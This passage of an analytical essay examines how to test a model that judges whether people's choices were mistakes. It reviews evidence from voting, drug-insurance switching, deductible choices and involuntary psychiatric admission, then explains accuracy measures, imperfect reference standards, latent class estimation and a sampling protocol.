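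Judging a vote by full information also lets luck affect the verdict, as it did with Railton's better-informed self. If the candidate kept his plans for the hospital secret, a vote for him was incorrect by Lau and Redlawsk's definition, even if it was sensible at the time.

### Insurance buyers who kept the dearer plan

Medicare Part D subsidizes prescription drug insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. Private companies sell the plans. Enrollees can switch once a year, but only about 10% do, according to *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* (Hodson and Bruine de Bruin, 2025). In 2009, only 5.2% had the plan that would have cost them least, and the average overspend was $368 a year.

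Yalun Zhang and Jason Abaluck put this verdict to some of the enrollees, in work that became a Yale undergraduate thesis in 2016. They walked people through Medicare's online plan finder, identified the cheapest plan for each person and asked about switching. Few were interested. Some said someone else, such as a family member, had chosen their plan. Others were satisfied enough with their plan and feared that a new one would turn out worse for some reason they hadn't foreseen. Benjamin and colleagues describe the thesis in a footnote but give no numbers, so it isn't clear how few people wanted to switch or which reason was more common.

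Larger studies found more willingness to switch, but many people still declined. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe 1,300 free consultations that trained pharmacy students gave between 2008 and 2010. Of the people they advised, 29% already had the cheapest plan, 39% were overpaying and accepted help to switch, and 33% were overpaying and declined. So about 54% of those who could have saved money acted on the verdict. They had all agreed to a consultation, so they were probably more open to advice than most enrollees.

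Some refusals may reflect sound preferences. In another group that student pharmacists advised, the median possible saving was $98 a year, and a person could reasonably decide that this was not worth the paperwork. In focus groups held by Stults, Baskin and colleagues (2017), people mentioned other considerations, such as having the same plan as their partner. Fear of the unforeseen can also be sensible, because the plan finder compares costs for the drugs a person takes now, and a new diagnosis could make the cheap plan expensive.

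Others distrusted the advice or the insurer. Hodson and Bruine de Bruin report that people with little confidence in their ability to choose may reject advice unless they know the source. They also report that many trusted their pharmacist. Some of that distrust is justified, because the advice can be wrong.

*Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) reports a randomized trial of a tool that recommended insurance plans to school employees in Oregon. The tool barely affected their choices, partly because many employees avoided it or ignored its advice. But when Abaluck and Gruber checked the recommendations with a more accurate calculator, they found that 61% were not the cheapest plan. Some employees had entered their employer's contribution wrongly, and the tool oversimplified the charges for treatment.

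Employees responded more to good recommendations than to bad ones. When the recommended plan was the cheapest, the recommendation made them 17.3 percentage points more likely to choose it. In the fifth of cases with the largest errors, where the recommended plan cost about $2,800 more than the best one, it made them only 4 points more likely to do so. The employees evidently had some idea of which advice to ignore. An investigator who took every refusal as stubbornness would have missed this and overrated the tool.

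The remaining explanations are inertia and not knowing how much switching would save. In one trial that Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe, 28% of people who received a letter showing their personal savings switched plans, compared with 17% of those who received no letter. So roughly 11 in 100 had kept their plan because they lacked information that a letter could supply. Most recipients still didn't switch. To find out whether they preferred their plan or kept it out of inertia, an interviewer could ask which plan they would pick if they had none. But making people choose again may not help them choose well. Abaluck and Gruber compared employees who had switched voluntarily with those whose plan had been discontinued, and concluded that more active choice would bring small improvements at most.

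The pattern of enrollees' drug plan choices can't easily show whether psychological biases explain them. *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) explained the choices with a model that included such biases, but *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers, 2015) showed that a version without them could explain the choices too. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's problem in a real market. Enrollees' later behavior is more informative. *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (2018) cites evidence that the people who overspent most in 2006 were the most likely to switch plans in 2007, and that switching saved them a lot of money, so some of them had apparently reached the economists' verdict by themselves.

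Even when people follow advice, they may not be admitting a mistake. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, analysed a trial of algorithmic advice on drug plans and found evidence that the advice worked partly by changing how much weight people gave to a plan's features. A person who switches for that reason may have chosen well by her earlier standards. They also predicted that people who did not seek the advice would have responded to it more than those who did, so the views of willing users may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

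### When one plan costs more whatever happens

The verdict is much stronger when the options differ only in what they cost. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied a large American firm whose employees chose among 48 health plans from the same insurer, with the same doctors and hospitals. The plans differed in price and in how they split medical bills. One difference was the deductible, which is the amount an employee pays before the insurance starts paying. Cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $750 typically cost more than $500 in extra premiums and could save an employee at most $250, so she would lose money however ill or healthy she was.

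Even so, 61% of employees who bought cover only for themselves chose plans like this, or 55% after allowing for tax. On average they could have saved $373 a year.

The employees might have had a reason, since someone who can't find $1,000 at short notice may prefer steady deductions from her pay to an unexpected bill. But those who chose these plans paid an average of $631 more in premiums to save $259 in medical bills, so for this reason to justify their choice, they would have to value a dollar saved on bills at 2.4 times a dollar of pay. Bhargava and colleagues doubt that this explains much, partly because most employees could probably have covered such bills in other ways, but they can't rule it out. The lowest-paid employees, who presumably had the least to fall back on, were the most likely to choose such plans.

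Nobody asked the employees themselves, but Bhargava and colleagues gave similar, simplified choices to people online. Even with just four plans that differed only in price and deductible, 66% chose one that was bound to cost them more. In a second experiment, 71% could not identify basic features of an insurance policy in a short story about someone's medical bills. Warning people that a poor choice could cost them nearly $500 a year made no difference, but a tutorial on comparing plans led to significantly better choices.

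This suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes, because people chose differently once they understood the plans. But the tutorial also included a rule of thumb for avoiding the more expensive plans, and some people may have followed it only because the experimenters recommended it. Between 30 and 40% kept choosing the more expensive plans. They may not have understood the tutorial, or they may have disliked large bills enough to pay extra to avoid them. Misunderstanding is the more likely explanation, because they had far fewer good reasons to choose a more expensive plan than Zhang and Abaluck's enrollees did.

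### Patients whom doctors treated against their will

Doctors can sometimes admit people to psychiatric hospitals without their consent. In the 1970s the American psychiatrist Alan Stone argued that a patient's likely gratitude after recovering could justify this, an argument known as the "thank you" theory. Under this theory, refusing treatment is a mistake that the patient will recognize once she is well. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, people who provide such treatment widely expect this gratitude.

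Follow-up studies of psychiatric patients only partly support the outside verdict that they needed hospital care. In the MacArthur Coercion Study, by William Gardner and colleagues, about half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital care later said they had needed it. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that, depending on the study, 33% to 81% of involuntary patients later thought their admission was justified or their treatment beneficial.

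In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed involuntary patients in ten European countries and interviewed 1,353 of them after three months. Of those interviewed, 62.6% approved of their admission, but the interviews covered only two-thirds of the original sample. The true share could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the missing patients approved, to 75%, if all of them did. Patients who resented their admission had a reason to avoid the interview, though others may have been hard to reach because they had recovered and moved on.

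Patients whom staff had medicated by force were somewhat less likely to approve than the rest (57.7% compared with 64.6%). Women and people with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder were also less likely to approve. The result for psychosis fits poorly with Stone's theory, because these are the patients whose illness seems most likely to have distorted their refusal. Either many of them were still too ill to recognize a mistake, or admission had served them less well.

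Patients can also think their admission was necessary without being thankful for it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognized on discharge that they had needed to be there, but a little over a third were pleased about it. Other patients accept the need for admission but object to how staff carried it out. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* describes interviews in which some people called compulsory care a necessary emergency brake, some called it an overreaction, and some said the practice needed improvement. A yes-or-no question about approval would force the last group to give a misleading answer.

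Some people who seem to agree with a verdict are only resigned to it. One patient in *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* doubted that the drugs were needed but feared being locked up for months and injected by force: "now I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue". In the European study, 11% of the patients interviewed were still in hospital and might well have worried that criticism would delay their release. Many others presumably still relied on the same services for treatment.

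Treatment can also change the person who judges it. If medication relieves a patient's delusions, her later view is probably a better guide to her interests than her refusal was. But she may instead have learned from months of talking with staff that agreeing with them counts as recovery. The South African study used a scale of insight into illness to measure whether patients recognized that they had needed hospital. A patient who still thinks the doctors were wrong scores lower on such a scale for saying so, so it is hard to count her disagreement as evidence against the doctors.

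Like Harman's parents, a patient might have been glad whether or not she was admitted. She knows what followed from her admission but can only imagine how she would have managed at home.

Patients' requests for compulsory treatment are better evidence that they endorse it than their gratitude afterwards. *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia*, a review of interview studies, found that some patients had asked for supervised treatment orders because they found them helpful. A person who asks for this while she is well and free to say no is judging her future refusals without having to justify treatment that has already happened. But few patients make such requests, and those requests are weak evidence of what other patients want.

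### Comparing the answers

The three areas used different reference standards, so the results in the table are not directly comparable.

| Area | Outside verdict | How people responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | A formula matched candidates to the voter's views | They voted again after reading about two candidates | Formula and voters agreed on just over 74% of votes |
| Drug insurance | An adviser found a cheaper plan | They accepted or declined help to switch | 54% of those overpaying accepted |
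| Psychiatric admission | Doctors overruled the patient's refusal | They said three months later whether they approved | 63% of those interviewed approved |

The voting figure includes votes that the formula classified as correct, while the other two figures cover only people whom an outsider thought mistaken. Insurance buyers had to act on their answer, which took effort and some trust in the adviser. Voters and patients only had to answer, but the patients were asked about treatment that doctors had already imposed on them.

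In every area, outsiders and the people concerned disagreed in about a quarter of cases or more, even though the outsiders had expert knowledge and, for insurance, a fairly objective measure of cost. None of the studies fully establishes who was right in those cases. Abaluck and Gruber came closest because they could check the tool's arithmetic, but more accurate arithmetic wouldn't show how much an employee minds an unexpected bill.

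Only the mock-election researchers put the same question to people whose choices the outsider approved of. The pharmacy students had no cheaper plan to offer people who already had the cheapest one. The European researchers followed only patients whom doctors had admitted, so they did not ask people who were assessed and sent home whether they approved of that decision. If 63% of those sent home would also have approved, the admitted patients' answers would be no evidence that the doctors had admitted the right people.

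## How should a model be scored when no standard is reliable?

An investigator who has asked people about both flagged and unflagged choices can score the model with a two-by-two table. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 1,000 workers each made a decision about a pension, and that she knows which 200 of them made a mistake.

| | Mistakes | Sound choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
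| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real mistakes that the model flags, here 160 out of 200, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound choices that it leaves unflagged, 720 out of 800, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged choices that really were mistakes, 160 out of 240, or 0.67. Precision matters most to a worker whose own choice has been flagged, because she needs to know how often the model's flags are right.

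Accuracy is the share of all choices that the model classifies correctly, which here is 88%. A model that never flags a mistake would be right about all 800 sound choices and so be 80% accurate, only 8 percentage points lower.

Kappa, the statistic that corrected for chance in the study of patients' relatives, removes this advantage. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The model flags 24% of choices and 20% are mistakes, so p_e is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80, or 0.656. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. For the model that never flags anything, p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. The correction can matter a good deal in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical work, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and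 a kappa of only 0.59.

Kappa can also mislead when one answer is very common, a problem that *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls the kappa paradox. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 workers made a mistake and the model has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It flags 16 of the 20 mistakes and 98 of the 980 sound choices. Kappa falls from 0.65 to 0.21, and precision falls from 0.67 to 0.14. An investigator should therefore report all four measures, along with how common mistakes were in the sample.

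Asking the model the same question twice does not replace any of this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a language model acting as a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still strongly favour answers because of their position in the prompt.

### When the standard makes errors of its own

In practice, the investigator doesn't know which choices were mistakes. She has a reference standard, such as the workers' own answers, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that workers recognise 70% of their mistakes and confirm 95% of their sound choices. Suppose also that their errors are independent of the model's, so they are no more likely to overlook a mistake if the model missed it too, or to disown a sound choice if the model flagged it.

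The workers admit 112 of the 160 real mistakes the model flags, and they wrongly disown 4 of the 80 sound choices it flags. So the investigator sees 116 flagged choices that workers call mistakes, and she can fill in the rest of the table in the same way.

| | Worker calls it a mistake | Worker calls it sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 116 | 124 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 696 | 760 |
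| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The model now appears to have a sensitivity of 0.64 (116 out of 180), a specificity of 0.85 (696 out of 820) and a precision of 0.48 (116 out of 240). The investigator would conclude that most of its flags are wrong, when in fact two-thirds of them are right. She would also find it slightly less accurate than the model that never flags anything (81% compared with 82%).

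Shared errors have the opposite effect. In the extreme case, the workers read the verdicts and agree with every one. They call all 240 flagged choices mistakes and all 760 unflagged choices sound, which makes sensitivity, specificity, precision and kappa all appear to be 1. But 80 of the flagged choices were sound, so the true precision is still 0.67.

A useless classifier can look good if it makes the same errors as the standard it is scored against. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss. The standard was wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier was wrong in all of those too. The classifier still earned a relatively high score on a popular measure of overall quality, because it agreed with the standard in 80% of cases: the 50% that both got right and the 30% that both got wrong.

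Weaker correlations between errors can also distort the score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test detects 80% of infections, while the standard detects 50% and never gives a false alarm. Measured against that standard, the test correctly appears to detect 80% of infections if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results for infected people have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%.

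An unreliable standard for error verdicts can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the standard. Workers who answer before seeing the verdict may make errors of their own, which will usually make the model look worse. Observers may share the model's conventions about free money, which will make it look better. If the model is told that the fund later doubled in value and the worker knows it too, both may mistake bad luck for a bad decision.

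Comparing two models on the same imperfect standard is somewhat safer than scoring one. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were badly wrong only when one test had a strong tendency to make the same errors as the standard and the other didn't. That could easily happen here if one model has learned from observers' judgements and the other hasn't. Scoring both against observers would then unfairly favour the first.

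### Correcting for a standard with known faults

An investigator who knows how often the standard is wrong can work backwards to the model's true accuracy, provided the errors are independent. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two ways of doing this and recommended one from Staquet and others. In its formula, N is the number of choices, F the number that the model flagged, M the number that workers call mistakes, b the number of flagged choices that workers call sound, and Sp the workers' specificity. The corrected sensitivity is

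(F × Sp − b) / (M − N × (1 − Sp)).

In the example, the formula gives (240 × 0.95 − 124) / (180 − 1,000 × 0.05) = 104 / 130 = 0.80, which is the true value. A matching formula recovers the specificity of 0.90.

The correction can be large. In one of Umemneku Chikere and colleagues' examples, a test for precancerous cells in people with HIV had an apparent sensitivity of 0.65 and specificity of 0.89 when compared with biopsies. But biopsies have a sensitivity of only 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91. Correcting for the biopsies' errors raised the test's sensitivity to 0.89 and its specificity to 0.96.

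The formula fails when errors are correlated. If the workers had copied the verdicts and the investigator still assumed that their answers were independent, she would calculate a sensitivity of 120%. She could at least tell that this was wrong, but a milder correlation would produce a believable figure that was too high. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that the formula can give impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people have the condition, even if the errors are independent.

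A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows rates like the workers' 0.70 and 0.95. Measuring them would take a better standard, and an investigator who had one would use it to score the model directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an uncorrected score measures agreement with whoever supplied the labels. Correcting the score carries any uncertainty about those people's error rates into the result.

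She could measure how well people recognise their mistakes in cases with a plain right answer, such as paying the same bill twice. But those error rates may not apply to pensions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a language model's error rates in judging one AI agent do not in general hold for another, because they can depend on the behaviour being judged. The same is probably true of people judging themselves, since admitting to paying a bill twice is much easier than admitting to mismanaging one's retirement.

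### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Some statistical methods estimate the error rates of several sources together, using only the pattern of agreement among them. Dawid and Skene devised one for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). An investigator could apply it to three sources of evidence about each worker's choice, such as the worker's own answer, her informed re-choice and the majority view of observers.

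The method begins with a guess about which choices were mistakes, such as the majority verdict of the sources. It treats the guess as correct and calculates each source's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses those figures to calculate a new probability that each choice was a mistake, giving more weight to the sources that seem more accurate. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

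Suppose it settles on 20% mistakes and these error rates:

| Source | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own answer | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Informed re-choice | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Observers | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If a worker calls her refusal a mistake and reverses it, but the observers call it sound, the weight for a mistake is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0168, and the weight against is 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0028. The probability of a mistake is therefore 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.0028), or 86%. If the observers call it a mistake but she neither calls it one nor reverses it, the probability is 9%.

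Whether anyone can learn this much without knowing the truth depends partly on whether the data supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With R sources that each answer yes or no, there are 2^R patterns of answers. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply 2^R − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are each source's sensitivity and specificity, plus the share of choices that are mistakes, for a total of 2R + 1.

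| Design | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if every pair of sources may share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources, 1 group | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 sources, 1 group | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 sources, 1 group | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 2 sources, 2 groups | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Two sources are too few in a single group, but Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that they can be enough in two groups (last row). This works if the condition is more common in one group than in the other and each test has the same error rates in both. Their example was a pair of skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 3% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the newer test missed 3.1% of cases. In a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed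 tuberculosis, it had missed 3.3%.

The match is reassuring, but it covers only how often the tests miss the disease. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but these were both skin tests. A person whose skin reacts for a reason other than the disease might well get a false positive on both.

The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and both tests are usually wrong. Hui and Walter excluded it by assuming that the established test was better than guessing. Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed planners and rewards pose much the same problem, and solving it also requires an assumption that can't be derived from the data. An investigator who uses this method on error verdicts has to assume that workers are right about their own choices more often than not.

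For pensions, the two groups might be workers who received a confusing form and workers who received a clear one. Mistakes should be more common in the first group. But a worker who never understood the confusing form may be worse at recognising her mistake later, in which case the error rates would differ between the groups.

### How shared errors defeat these methods

Suppose the three sources are the model, the observers and the workers' own answers, and that the model and the observers share a convention so completely that they always agree. The workers answer independently, with the same 0.70 and 0.95 as before. Apart from the mirror image, the only solution that fits the data is one in which the model and the observers never make an error. The workers then appear to recognise only 48% of their mistakes, so they look like the least reliable source even though their standards are the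 ones that are supposed to count.

This solution reproduces every observed frequency exactly, so no test of fit could reveal the problem. Less extreme cases are hard to detect too. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which shared errors when the disease was present. Assuming independence typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by 9 percentage points, and in some cases by 40. Standard checks identified the right pair only 10 to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests in at least half the cases.

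Adding the shared errors to the equations usually leaves too many unknowns to solve for. In Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe's *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021), the data no longer determined a single answer once these errors were added. Four sources in one group supply 15 numbers, which could be enough to let a few pairs share errors, but an investigator would have to choose those pairs from what she knows about the sources.

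Researchers now use Dawid and Skene's method on panels of language models that grade other models' work, where the same difficulty arises. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that one common measure of a panel's uncertainty is zero whether its members are all right or all wrong. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so asking five of them about the worker's pension may add little to asking one.

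Dawid and Skene's method also sorts cases into distinct classes, whereas mistakes may come in degrees. For example, a worker may have slightly misjudged how much she could afford to save. *AGORA* (2026) shows that the method uses the wrong model of the data when the quality being judged is continuous, and that collecting more cases does not remove all of the resulting error. Even if two classes fit the data well, they may separate choices that look imprudent from those that don't, rather than mistakes from sound choices.

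### Telling mistakes from their neighbours

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to find out what a psychological test actually measures. A researcher measures several traits by several methods and calculates the correlation between every pair of results. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those measures use the same method. The relationships between the traits should also look similar whichever method the researcher uses.

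Few of the tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did well. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four qualities. Ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the rating and the test of the same quality correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children had apparently formed a general opinion of each classmate and used it to rate every quality. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers on 11 aspects of leadership. The two ratings of the same aspect agreed better than ratings of different aspects for only one of the 11.

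A researcher studying error verdicts could treat mistakes, and the things easily confused with them, as the traits. She would ask each worker, the model and observers whether declining was a mistake, how much the worker cares about life after seventy, whether the worker has since changed her mind, and whether things turned out badly through bad luck. Suppose that the model's error verdicts correlate at 0.35 with the workers' own view that they chose wrongly, but at 0.50 with how little they care about life after seventy. The higher correlation suggests that the model is mostly detecting unusual preferences, although the 0.35 alone would look like modest success.

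This comparison doesn't need a perfect standard, and it can expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. But it cannot measure the model's precision, and it also works less well when methods overlap. If observers and the model both confuse unusual preferences with mistakes, they will agree about both. Researchers have since built more complex statistical versions. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these often fail to reach a solution and that experts disagree about how to set them up. It proposes a version that keeps Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons and corrects for random measurement error.

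### Agents whose preferences are known

An investigator can avoid an unreliable standard by testing the model on artificial agents. If she gives an agent its preferences and faults, she knows which of its choices are mistakes.

The closest recent example tests only part of this. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models written personas that specified what to value from among the agent's own earnings, a partner's earnings, the gap between the two and the environment. The agents then played three games against scripted partners. In one game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common fund. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.

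Abels and colleagues used the agents' choices to infer what the agents preferred and five ways they might fail to act on those preferences. An agent might choose imprecisely, give too little weight to later rounds, look only one step ahead, tend to repeat its last move, or occasionally pick at random. The inferred preferences matched the personas fairly closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in a separate set of simple choices. A model that allowed for the five faults also predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect play.

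But a model may not follow an instruction to adopt a persona. Agents told to care only about the environment appeared to give it 98% of the weight in one game and 42% in another. Either the instruction had less effect in the second game or the method misread the agents' choices, and nobody can tell which. Abels and colleagues also did not plant any faults, so their experiment tests whether a method can recover preferences, but not whether the faults it infers are real. They acknowledge that estimating preferences and faults together does not establish a unique way to separate them.

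A stricter test would use simple programs instead of personas. One program might be written to prefer a pension but overlook the employer's contribution on 30% of forms. Another might be written to prefer cash and read every form correctly. The investigator would show the model the programs' choices, along with some of the circumstances, and ask which choices were mistakes. She could score the answers exactly.

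An evaluator could also check whether the model's confidence matches the evidence it has. Suppose that 100 programs decline a pension match. Sixty of them want cash, and the other 40 want a pension but misread the form. If the model sees identical records for all 100, its best possible answer is a 40% chance of a mistake in every case. A model that is 90% confident, either way, is overconfident.

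Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a model, since people are much harder to interpret than a program with one fault. Passing it would be weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the programs make only the errors their designer thought of and face outside pressures, such as having to pay rent, only if she includes them.

### A protocol for testing verdicts on real people

The following protocol combines the methods above with the safeguards from the earlier experiments. No published study appears to have used all of it.

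1. Before collecting answers, write down what will count as endorsement, including the settings in which people will judge their choices.
2. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged choices, and record the chance that each choice had of entering the sample.
3. Give people the relevant facts and ask whether each choice served what they wanted, without revealing the verdict. Accept "cannot tell" as an answer.
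4. Let them choose again, with placebo revisions for comparison.
5. Show verdicts, including some sham ones, to a separate group.
6. Ask everyone again later, and report how many did not reply.
7. Report the results separately for each source of evidence and each group of people, with margins of error.

The second step is easy to neglect because flagged choices are more interesting. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes the same habit in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have tested positive. An investigator who asks only about flagged choices can estimate precision but learns nothing about the mistakes the model missed. If she assumes the unflagged choices were all sound, sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

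Sampling both flagged and unflagged choices solves this, as long as the investigator weights the results. Suppose the model has judged 10,000 choices and flagged 2,400 of them. The investigator asks about 400 flagged and 400 unflagged choices, and for simplicity the answers are all correct. She finds 267 mistakes in the first sample and 21 in the second. Each flagged choice in the sample represents 6 in the full set, and each unflagged choice represents 19. She therefore estimates 1,602 flagged mistakes and 399 missed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. If she pooled the samples without weighting them, she would calculate 267 / 288, or 93%.

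The size of the samples limits how much she can conclude. The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 400 flagged choices and a precision of 50%, that is about 5 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 choices. The estimate of missed mistakes is shakier, because it rests on only 21 cases. The true rate among unflagged choices could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and since there are 7,600 of them, sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 87%. No sample size will correct for a biased standard, however.

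"Cannot tell" should remain a separate answer in the results. Suppose workers call 180 of the 400 flagged choices mistakes and 140 sound, and cannot tell about the other 80. Precision is 56% among the 320 choices they could judge. If the undecided cases all have a right answer, precision over all 400 could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. But some may have no right answer because the worker has no settled view, and a confident verdict either way would then be unjustified.

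Results from different sources should also stay separate. Suppose the answers look like this:

| Who judged the choices | Share of flagged choices called mistakes | Share of unflagged choices called mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 85% | 10% |
| Workers, before seeing any verdict | 50% | 20% |
| The same workers a year later | 45% | 20% |

The first column averages 60%, which describes none of the three. The separate figures suggest that the model predicts what observers think much better than what the workers think, and that the workers' answers were fairly stable over the year. To be sure the answers were stable, the investigator would also need to know how many workers changed theirs, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

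An overall figure can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 400 flagged workers were behind on their rent. If 20 of them and 180 of the other 300 say they made a mistake, precision is 50% overall, but 60% for workers who were up to date and 20% for those in arrears. By their own account, the model was wrong about 80 of the 100 workers in arrears. The margin of error for this smaller group is about 8 points, so the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.
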